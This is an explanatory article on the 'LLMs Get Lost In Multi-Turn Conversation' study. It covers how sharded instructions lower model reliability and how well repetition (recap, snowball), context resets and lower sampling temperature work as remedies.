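# Philippe Laban's tests of recap, snowball and lower temperature as fixes for unreliable multi-turn conversations

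## How the study measured unreliability in multi-turn conversations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which are programs that continue text. In a multi-turn conversation, the user sends several messages, and the model receives the whole conversation so far before each reply. People often use these conversations to work out what they want, so their first message tends to be underspecified, meaning that it lacks details the model needs to answer correctly. They supply those details later. In most tests of language models, the model instead receives one complete instruction and gives one answer.

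In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models the same tasks in a single message and spread over several messages. When the details arrived over several messages, scores fell by 39% on average, and a model could succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. The researchers also tested simple remedies on two of the models, including repeating the user's earlier messages and lowering the randomness with which a model picks its words. Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville were at Microsoft Research, and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou were at Salesforce Research. Laban and Hayashi were equal first authors.

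The first version of the paper came out in May 2025. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR (2026) counted 5,357 accepted papers, and this one won one of the two Outstanding Paper awards. Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), lists the prize as a "Best Paper Award". The prize committee, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), singled out the experimental design in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*.

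### Cutting an instruction into shards

The design starts from existing test questions with known answers. One of them, from a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K, concerns a boy named Jay who is making snowballs. The authors cut it into five pieces, which they call shards:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
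4. He wants 60 of them.
5. Every quarter of an hour, 2 melt.

Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. A model that calculates the answer after the fourth message, before the user mentions the melting, will get three hours.

The first shard always states the overall goal, and each later one adds a single piece of information that makes sense in any order. A language model proposed the cuts and the new wording. The authors then ran each candidate ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of shards and ten times as a shuffled list, and threw it out if either list scored below 80% of the original. Two of them reviewed every surviving instruction by hand. That left about 600 instructions across six tasks:

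- **Code:** write a Python function.
- **Database:** write a database query in SQL.
- **Actions:** write the commands that make a piece of software carry out a request.
- **Math:** solve a word problem.
- **Data-to-Text:** write a caption for a table.
- **Summary:** summarize about twenty documents, with citations.

The first four are pass or fail, which counts as 100 or 0. Captions and summaries get a graded score between those limits.

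### A SHARDED conversation, step by step

In the condition called SHARDED, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. This user simulator holds all the shards and decides which one to reveal next. The model under test gets whatever background the task requires, such as the layout of a database, but no hint that the request is incomplete or that more messages will follow. The conversation then runs in a loop:

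1. The user simulator sends the first shard.
2. The model replies in any way it likes.
3. A classifier sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. If it is an answer attempt, another program pulls out the answer itself (a number, say, or a block of code) and scores it.
4. A correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise the simulator picks the shard that best fits the exchange so far, rewords it and sends it, never more than one per message. The conversation also ends when no shards remain.

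(Captions and summaries need no simulated user. There the shards are pieces of the source material, and every reply counts as an attempt.)

Laban and colleagues reproduce one such conversation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The first message contained only a question about the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model made up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and started calculating, though it could have replied with a question about which pastries he had. The next five messages stated that there were 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that each mini had a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll had 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. That comes to 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, or 85,000 in total. The model calculated the figures for rolls and muffins correctly in its fifth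 and sixth replies, but the sixth gave 45,000 as the answer and left out the rolls. Much of an earlier reply was a revision of the calories in the imaginary croissant. All six replies counted as answer attempts, and all were wrong.

A conversation's score is the score of its best attempt. With five shards, the model gets up to five attempts, compared with one in a single-message test, and a lucky early guess earns full credit. This rule favours SHARDED, so it cannot explain why SHARDED scores were lower and, if anything, makes the drop look smaller than it is.

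### FULL and CONCAT

The study compares multi-turn conversations with two single-message conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction, and in CONCAT, it gets all the shards as a bullet list.

CONCAT tests whether the rewording, rather than the number of messages, lowered scores by losing information or making the text choppy. If so, CONCAT scores should fall too. They averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. Only the smallest models lost much more, with three of them at 86% to 92%.

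The 95.1% is slightly inflated because the authors had already discarded the instructions that did badly as a list, so it is a poor guide to how much rewording hurts in general. It still works as a control because the SHARDED conversations used the same screened instructions. Roughly the same words lowered a model's score by about 5% when given in one message and by 39% when spread over several.

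### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it can answer the same instruction well once and badly the next time. To capture this, the authors ran every instruction ten times for each model and condition. Write $S_1, \dots, S_N$ for the scores from those $N = 10$ runs, each between 0 and 100. Laban and colleagues define three measures:

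$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Averaged performance, $P$, is the mean score. Aptitude, $A$, is the 90th percentile score, which shows how the model does near its best. Unreliability, $U$, is the 90th percentile score minus the 10th, so a high $U$ means that scores differ widely between good and bad runs. The authors calculate all three for each instruction and then average over instructions.

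On a pass-or-fail task, these percentiles are fairly coarse measures. If a model gets an instruction right in six runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. Averaged over many instructions, $U$ is close to the share of instructions on which the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

The same fall in $P$ can therefore mean quite different things. The authors illustrate this with an imaginary model that faces ten instructions, ten times each, and drops from 90 in FULL to 60 in SHARDED:

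| Case | Result | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 9 instructions always right, 1 always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, aptitude lost | 6 always right, 4 always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| SHARDED, reliability lost | 9 right in six or seven runs of ten, 1 always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

For a user the difference is large. When aptitude drops, the model can no longer do certain tasks, and trying again is pointless. When reliability drops, it can still do nearly all of them, but nobody knows in advance which run will fail. Real models mix the two. In the authors' mixed example three instructions are always right, five are right in six runs of ten and two are always wrong, which gives $P = 60$ and $A = 80$. (They put $U$ at 60 for this case, though their own formula gives 50.)

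In SHARDED alone, the simulated user rewords its messages in each run and may reveal the shards in a different order, so $U$ reflects some randomness from the user as well as the model.

### Results for the models of early 2025

The 15 models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, all current in the spring of 2025, along with older and much smaller models. Newer models have since replaced them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the prize committee discussed the "dated models" and decided that the conclusions still hold for the latest ones. The committee made that judgement without new measurements.

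Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL on every task. Models lost an average of 39% of their FULL score. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on Database. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, did no better than the rest.

The decline was mostly in reliability. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, from an average of about 24 points to about 50. In FULL, the stronger models were also more reliable, with an unreliability of 14 for GPT-4.1 and 49 for the small Llama model. That advantage mostly disappeared in SHARDED, where GPT-4.1 scored 47 and the Llama model 56.

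Hardly anyone reveals a request one fact at a time, so Laban and his co-authors also tested instructions split into fewer pieces. They divided 31 of their more complex instructions into anywhere from one to eight shards each and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 when the instruction came in two messages instead of one. These were all long instructions, so the result may not carry over to a simple request with one detail missing.

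Splitting a task across several messages does not seem to cause the problem by itself either. When the same two models translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores did not drop. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less on its own, whereas learning that snowballs are melting changes the whole answer.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues went back through the conversation logs and suggest four reasons why the models get lost.

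The first is that models answer too early. On Code and Math, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first answer attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered immediately, which left nothing to compare. The gap is large, but it is a correlation, and the rule for ending a conversation may inflate it. A correct first attempt ends the conversation, so if the study counted only the turns that took place, that attempt falls in the last fifth however early it came.

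Models also rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers. They patch an old attempt when they should start over, which makes their answers longer. On four tasks, the final attempts in SHARDED conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers in the single-message conditions. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED, compared with 668 in FULL. In the pastry conversation, for example, the croissant the model invented was still on the list three messages later.

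Models also underuse information from the middle of the conversation. In the Summary task, citations show which documents a model drew on. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations went to the last batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third.

The last suspected cause of unreliability is long replies. On five of the six tasks, models did better in conversations where they wrote shorter replies. On Code, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the fifth with the longest averaged 42.5. The exception was Actions, where conversations with the shortest replies scored worst. Laban and his coauthors guess that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for.

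None of these analyses changed one behaviour while holding the others fixed, so they cannot show how much of the drop each cause accounts for. The causes also overlap, because a model that answers early has to guess at the missing details, and those guesses make its replies longer and give it a wrong answer to build on.

### Limits of the study

The tasks all have answers that a program can check or grade. All the conversations were text, and the users wrote in English. The study did not test creative writing, other languages or images.

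The simulated user is the more serious limit. The authors checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, which suggests that the simulator worked as designed but not that real people behave the same way. The authors think their figures understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every necessary detail in the end and never wanders off or gives up. But their instructions to GPT-4o-mini, which played the user, also describe someone lazy and in a hurry. They don't ask it to correct mistakes, and it rarely did. A real person who saw a chocolate croissant in the first reply would probably have objected, and the model might then have recovered.

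## Repeating the user's earlier messages: recap and snowball

Many products use agent frameworks such as LangChain and Autogen, which split up a task, look up information, run tools and decide what text the model receives at each step. If this software could also give the model everything the user has said in one piece, it may not matter that models handle conversations badly. Laban and colleagues tested this idea with two simple procedures, RECAP and SNOWBALL, which both repeat what the user has already said.

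### The two procedures

RECAP adds one more turn to a finished SHARDED conversation. In the example of Jay's snowballs, the user has already sent five messages, one for each shard. A sixth message repeats all five, and the model gets another try. The researchers ran this extra turn on each of their existing SHARDED logs, so any difference between the two scores comes from that turn alone.

SNOWBALL repeats the messages as it goes. Its template opens with "Just to reiterate", lists the earlier messages as bullet points and adds the new one after "Also". The fourth message about Jay would look roughly like this:

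> Just to reiterate:
> - how long till Jay can start the snowball fight
> - he's up against his sister
> - he makes 20 an hour
>
> Also, he wants 60 of them.

The fifth message repeats all of this and adds the melting. By then the model has received the opening question five times, and the user has made 15 statements, compared with 5 in SHARDED. With $n$ shards the count is $n(n+1)/2$, so repetition builds up quickly in long conversations. Because SNOWBALL changes every user message after the first, the researchers had to run its conversations from scratch.

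The published descriptions of RECAP differ on whether the extra message also tells the model its earlier answers were wrong. In the main text of the ICLR version, Laban and colleagues say it does, but they leave this out of both descriptions in the appendix. Their May 2025 version reports the same scores and describes RECAP only as a SHARDED conversation followed by a CONCAT turn. Telling the model it was wrong gives it new information, which a real user often doesn't have. If the model did receive that hint, some of RECAP's gain may come from the hint and not from the repetition.

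### How much of the loss they recovered

The researchers tried both procedures on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They used all the sharded instructions from the four pass-or-fail tasks (Code, Database, Actions and Math) and ran each instruction ten times. These are the averaged performance scores:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
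| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

To see how far each remedy closes the gap, divide its gain over SHARDED by the whole loss from FULL to SHARDED:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{remedy}} - P_{\text{SHARDED}}}{P_{\text{FULL}} - P_{\text{SHARDED}}}$$

GPT-4o-mini loses 36.4 points in SHARDED. SNOWBALL recovers 11.4 of them (31%), and RECAP recovers 16.1 (44%). GPT-4o loses 33.9 points, of which SNOWBALL recovers 6.2 (18%) and RECAP 17.5 (52%).

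Laban and colleagues put SNOWBALL's recovery at 15–20%. That fits GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o-mini, where SNOWBALL recovered nearly a third of the loss. Their range doesn't match the gain as a percentage of the SHARDED score either, which is 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-4o.

Laban and his colleagues report only averages for recap and snowball, without aptitude or unreliability. That is a pity, because SHARDED mainly hurt reliability. The averages show that the models succeeded more often, but not whether their results on a given instruction became more predictable.

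RECAP did better than SNOWBALL on both models, but Laban and colleagues call it unrealistic because it requires knowing in advance which message will be the last. That is possible in the simulation, where the user has a fixed number of shards to reveal, but a real user may always think of another requirement. The researchers therefore treat SNOWBALL as the better guide to what repetition could achieve in practice.

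The scoring rule may also inflate RECAP's score. Only the best attempt counts, and RECAP keeps every success from the SHARDED log and adds one more attempt, so it cannot score lower than SHARDED. SNOWBALL starts from scratch and gets no extra attempt. Some failed conversations might have succeeded if the user had only written "try again". The study did not test this, so RECAP's lead over SNOWBALL could come partly from the extra attempt.

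### The model's wrong answers stay in the conversation

By the last message, RECAP and SNOWBALL have both put all the user's information in one place, as CONCAT does. Yet CONCAT scores 17.9 points higher than RECAP on GPT-4o-mini and 14.3 points higher on GPT-4o. The main difference is that RECAP and SNOWBALL keep the model's earlier replies, including any details it invented and any wrong answers it gave, while CONCAT has no earlier conversation. With Jay's snowballs, the model may receive a full calculation ending in "three hours" just above the corrected list.

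On pass-or-fail tasks, RECAP can improve on SHARDED only by fixing conversations that failed. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of SHARDED conversations, and RECAP raised its score by 17.5 points, so it fixed about 43% of those failures. A fresh start with a CONCAT list would have fixed at least 77% of them, even if all of GPT-4o's CONCAT failures, which make up 9.1% of attempts, fell on the conversations that SHARDED had lost. For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP fixed about 32%, and a fresh start would have fixed at least 68%.

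RECAP and CONCAT word the shards differently. CONCAT lists the original shards under an instruction to take them all into account, while RECAP lists the simulated user's rewordings. The simulator could have lost information when rewording them, but the researchers found few such errors when they checked its conversations by hand, so this probably explains little of the gap.

### A warning in the system prompt

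Repetition does not stop the model from guessing in the first place. Laban and colleagues also tried adding a one-sentence warning to GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They told the model that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification.

Laban and colleagues then reran the SHARDED conversations. Code rose from 61.3 to 68.0, Database from 42.3 to 45.2 and Math from 67.9 to 68.7, but Actions fell from 65.0 to 59.0. The average rose from 59.1 to 60.2, which recovers about 3% of the loss. They don't explain the drop on Actions. It may be related to reply length, since a clarifying question is a short reply and Actions was the only task where conversations with the shortest replies did worst.

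The test used a one-sentence instruction on one model, and a more forceful instruction might help more. Still, the result suggests that telling GPT-4o it may ask questions isn't enough to keep it from getting lost.

### When repetition also improves a search

In one later test, repetition closed the whole gap for some systems. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, reran both remedies on systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions that each required the model to combine several facts into shards, and tried the remedies with three language models and seven search methods. In their standard test, the system used the user's latest message as the search query.

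The results depended heavily on the search method:

| Search methods | RECAP: share recovered | SNOWBALL: share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG, LightRAG, ToG-2 | 92–123% | 94–117% |
| Dense, RAPTOR, HippoRAG2 | 7–39% (range includes BM25) | 38–49% |
| BM25 | within the 7–39% range | worse than SHARDED |

The three methods in the first row use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the message before searching. The others search with the message itself. BM25, for example, looks for documents that contain the same words. In these other systems, a repeated list is both a reminder for the model and a search query, and chatty fragments make a poor query for BM25. Handa and Azad conclude that repetition helps only when the repeated text also works as a query.

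The full recoveries are less impressive than they look because the losses were much smaller than in the original test. Across the ten models in the wider study, scores with the three most successful search methods fell only about 4 to 7 points between FULL and SHARDED, on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost 34 to 36 points in the original test. Some of the smaller loss also occurred because the search received only a fragment of the question, which repetition fixes directly. As for recoveries above 100%, Handa and Azad also score the best attempt, which gives a long conversation more chances than a single question.

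Another difference is that Handa and Azad told every model from the start that it could ask for clarification. The models asked in about 41% of their SHARDED replies, which may have left fewer wrong answers in the conversation to weaken the effect of the repeated list.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a model's earlier answers would help it solve sharded school arithmetic problems. They kept all the user's messages and replaced each of the model's replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the cases that recovered, the model had originally invented a detail and carried it through several turns, while in others a faulty argument had led it to call the problem impossible.

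Huang and colleagues also looked at real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug. When its previous reply was removed from the context, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution". They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 replies for it, and it flagged 104 (14%).

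A long conversation might confuse a model regardless of its content, so the researchers ran a further check on the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of pollution. They replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the 96 new answers. Some of the flags might have disappeared on any second try, and unrelated text has no relevant mistakes to copy, but the result makes length alone an unlikely explanation.

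ERGO, an earlier method, removes the old replies only when the model seems uncertain. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, measure uncertainty with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For a reply of $n$ tokens, they calculate the average

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. If $\bar H$ rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt without the old conversation, and the exchange continues from there.

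Khalid and colleagues report averages over five tasks, the four above plus Data-to-Text:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SHARDED | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| SNOWBALL | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| RECAP | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| "FULL" | 73.8 | 79.2 |

On these figures, ERGO nearly closes the gap. But the table is not an independent replication of the earlier results, because Khalid and colleagues say they took their baseline figures from Laban and colleagues. Their "FULL" scores are five-task averages of the original CONCAT scores, and their SHARDED scores are also the original ones. They don't say whether they reran RECAP and SNOWBALL. They may have reused the original four-task results and added Data-to-Text, since scores of about 22 to 26 on that task would give exactly the averages in the table.

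ERGO's gain is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o restarted only about once every 51 shards, and a question had about 6 shards, so there was about one restart in every eight or nine conversations. Even if each restart turned a certain failure into a success, the average would rise by only about 12 points, but the table shows a rise of 24. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a maximum rise of about 21 points, but the reported rise is 27.5. Unless large differences between tasks distort these averages, some of the gain must come from something other than the restarts. One known difference between the studies is that Khalid and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Laban and colleagues used one from November.

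A smaller test within the ERGO study avoids some of this trouble because it compares ways of timing restarts. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B on Actions, restarting when entropy rose gained 12.5 points over SHARDED, compared with 8.5 for restarting every five shards and 4.5 for restarting at random. The entropy rule also needed the fewest restarts. This supports the idea that timing matters, though the test used only 50 questions.

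Laban later co-wrote *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which describes a method of this kind. A second model checks the conversation before each reply from the first. It writes out what the user wants, using only the user's messages, then compares the first model's replies with that description. In the version called Reset, if the second model finds a serious problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a restatement of any work that model judged correct.

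The researchers tested this on difficult instructions from the original study, replaying old conversations and regenerating only the last reply. On Code, a version that limited the number of resets raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. On Math, Code and Actions, it improved accuracy by 55% to 84% as much as deleting all the model's replies did, and on Database it did better than deletion. These percentages aren't comparable with the recovery figures for RECAP and SNOWBALL because the researchers chose these instructions for their difficulty.

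They also found that old answers can mislead the second model. When it could see the first model's replies while writing its description, accuracy on Math and Code fell below the level without any intervention. Telling it to use only the user's stated requirements did not bring accuracy back to that level. This makes RECAP's partial success less surprising, since RECAP lists the user's earlier messages for the original model but leaves all of that model's old replies in the conversation.

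Some requests depend on the model's earlier replies, though. The model can't sharpen the second sentence of a draft, for example, if the draft has been deleted. Huang and colleagues studied real conversations and found that deleting all the model's replies lowered quality modestly, while replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better.

Deleting the model's turns does far more damage when the model uses software tools, because it also deletes what the tools returned. In *Agentic Context Management*, deleting those turns reduced every model's score to 0% on tau2-bench, a test that involves tools. The new method avoided that drop, but no version of it did better than leaving the conversation unchanged. The sharded tasks suit deletion best because the user's messages always add up to the complete instruction.

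## Lowering the sampling temperature

Laban and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. Unlike repeating or deleting messages, this doesn't change the text the model receives. It looks like an obvious thing to try because models in SHARDED often passed in one run and failed in the next, and it only requires changing one setting.

### What temperature does

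Before each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing by a smaller $T$ stretches the differences between scores, so the likeliest token gets a larger share. Suppose a model is about to answer the opening question about Jay's snowballs, and only three first words are possible:

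| First word | Score | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| "How" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| "Assuming" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The formula divides by T, so it can't be used at T = 0, and the software takes the token with the highest score instead. At T = 0.5, the choice of token is still quite random. If a reply involved ten choices as open as this one, two runs would agree on all ten only about 7% of the time.

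At T = 0, a model should always give the same reply to the same text. If the simulated user also runs at T = 0, every run of a conversation should be identical and get the same score. Unreliability (U), the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores, should then be zero.

### The experiment

Laban and colleagues ran 40 instructions, ten each from Code, Database, Actions and Math, on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They set the model's temperature to 1.0 (the default, used in the main study), 0.5 or 0.0. In SHARDED they also varied the user simulator's temperature across the same three values, which gave nine combinations. They ran every instruction 20 times per condition, up from ten in the main study, to get better estimates of the percentiles. The total was 24,000 conversations.

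This is how unreliability changed when the model's temperature went from 1.0 to 0.0:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 0.0 | GPT-4o, T = 1.0 | GPT-4o, T = 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| SHARDED, user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| SHARDED, user at 0.5 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 31.8 |
| SHARDED, user at 0.0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

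Lowering the temperature cut unreliability by 53% to 84% when the whole request came in one message. It helped much less in SHARDED conversations, where the request was spread over several turns. Even with the assistant and the simulated user both at temperature zero, which should have eliminated unreliability, about 30 points remained.

A developer can set the model's temperature but not the user's, so the row with the user's temperature at 1.0 is probably the closest to practice. In that row, GPT-4o improved by 9.2 points and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve.

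### Where the authors' summary differs from their table

Laban and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini became no more reliable at any user temperature, while GPT-4o improved slightly, by 15–20%. They are about right on GPT-4o (17% to 22% in the table) but wrong about GPT-4o-mini in one of the three rows. At a user temperature of 0.0, its unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5, or 21%, a relative improvement as large as GPT-4o's. At 0.5, it rose by 8.8 points. Their conclusion does hold for GPT-4o-mini's average over the three rows, which barely changed (40.0 to 40.7).

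In the main text of the ICLR version, Laban and colleagues make the stronger claim that lowering the temperature brought no improvement in SHARDED conversations. This omits GPT-4o's gains.

Percentages also make the contrast with single messages look sharper. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in FULL fell by 9.2 points, as did GPT-4o's in SHARDED with the user's temperature at 1.0. That is a 58% drop in FULL but only 22% in SHARDED, which started from a much higher level. Still, the unreliability that remains is what matters to a user, and it was 6.8 points in FULL and 31.8 in SHARDED.

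The results at T = 0.5 are another reason not to read much into small changes. Unreliability fell with each drop in the assistant's temperature for both models in FULL and CONCAT, but it moved up and down in SHARDED. It went from 41.0 to 43.8 to 31.8 for GPT-4o with the user temperature at 1.0, and from 38.5 to 28.0 to 30.5 for GPT-4o-mini with the user temperature at 0.0.

### How coarse the measure is

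All four tasks are pass or fail, so each instruction gets 20 scores of either 0 or 100. A percentile can fall between two of these scores, and the usual method then interpolates between them. With that method, U depends on the number of failures like this:

| Failures in 20 runs | Average score | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100 or 95 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 17 | 15 | 100 |
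| 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 or 20 | 5 or 0 | 0 |

The researchers almost certainly used this method. Averaging values of 0, 10 and 100 over 40 instructions always gives a multiple of 0.25, and every figure in their table is a multiple of 0.25, allowing for rounding.

One extra failure can therefore raise an instruction's U from 10 to 100. If a model's true failure rate on an instruction is 10%, about a third of 20-run batches will give a U of 100 by chance. Large improvements can also leave U unchanged. If a lower temperature cut the failure rate from 50% to 20%, U would still be 100 in about four batches out of five. Flat U figures for SHARDED therefore don't prove that lowering the temperature had no effect on how often the models failed.

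Each of the 40 instructions that moves from 0 to 100 adds 2.5 points to the average. GPT-4o-mini's 8-point improvement with the user's temperature at 0.0 therefore amounts to about three instructions, and the 8.8-point rise in the row above it to about four. Neither change is good evidence of a real effect. Even if exactly three instructions became reliable and none became unreliable, three changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

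The comparison between one message and several is more reliable. At T = 0, GPT-4o's score of 2.8 in FULL most likely comes from one instruction with a U of 100 and another with 10. In SHARDED, with the user's temperature also at 0, about 11 instructions had a U of 100. A difference of that size on the same 40 instructions is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test covered only two models from 2024 and four kinds of task, and neither model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

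### How one different token can change a conversation

Laban and colleagues attribute the remaining unreliability to a cascade, in which one different token in an early reply can affect everything that follows in the conversation. A single-message test limits how much runs can diverge because it has only one reply.

Two runs of Jay's snowball problem could diverge at the first word of the model's reply. In one run, the model begins with "How" and asks how many snowballs Jay wants, and the simulated user answers 60. In the other, the model begins with "Assuming" and invents a target of 100. The user might then mention that Jay makes 20 an hour, and the model calculates that he needs five hours. By the third message, the two runs contain different facts in a different order, and one also contains a wrong answer. Setting T = 0 only makes the model give the same reply to the same text, so it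 does nothing to bring the two conversations back together.

The simulated user can also start a cascade, because at a temperature of 1.0 it words its messages differently in each run. For GPT-4o-mini, with the model's own temperature at 0, lowering the user's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and then 0.0 reduced unreliability from 51.0 to 40.5 and then 30.5. This effect was larger than that of lowering the model's temperature in any row of the results table. For GPT-4o, lowering the user's temperature made almost no difference (31.8, 31.8 and 29.7).

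A cascade is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the scores and did not report where the runs diverged. A simpler factor, GPT-4o's much lower accuracy in SHARDED than in FULL, may also contribute. Small changes in wording seldom turn a pass into a fail when a model gets nearly everything right, but they cause more unreliability when it is right a little over half the time, because more instructions are borderline.

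### Why T = 0 still gives different replies

Runs still differ when both temperatures are zero, which Laban and colleagues attribute to floating-point arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round results, and the order of addition can change the answer. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ gets 0, but if it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

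A common explanation for why the order would change between two identical requests is that a graphics chip splits the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this explanation and found that it misses the main cause. Running the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave results that matched to the last bit.

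They point instead to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several of them, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

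Thinking Machines tested this by asking the open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at T = 0, with the same prompt each time. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix also made the calculations slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

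Laban and colleagues ran their two models on OpenAI and Microsoft servers, so batching probably explains much of the variation they saw at T = 0. Nobody has checked this for the SHARDED conversations.

### A repeatable model can be wrong every time

If both models in the simulation ran at T = 0 on servers with this fix, U would be exactly zero, but the model could still get lost. A model that gives Jay the same wrong answer, "three hours", in all 20 runs is perfectly reliable on that instruction.

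Removing all the randomness could make a model more reliable but lower its aptitude. An instruction that the model gets right in 12 of 20 runs would then be one it gets right either every time or never, and its average score over many such instructions could stay the same.

Laban and colleagues report only unreliability (U) for the temperature test, not average scores or aptitude. U falls just as much when an instruction starts to fail in every run as when it starts to pass in every run. So we can't tell from the test whether GPT-4o's lower U values in SHARDED came from more right answers or from more consistent wrong ones.

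### Many leading models no longer offer the setting

Developers can't lower the temperature on some of the best current models. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings that limit the choice to the likelier tokens. Some values make the request fail. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the version that dropped all three settings.

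OpenAI has a similar rule. According to LiteLLM, a software tool that also connects developers to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is switched on. Under these rules, developers cannot lower the temperature to make the models' responses less random. Laban and colleagues think models should be reliable without that adjustment.

Developers can apparently still lower the temperature on some older models. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature.

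## The case for fixing the model, and what later work shows

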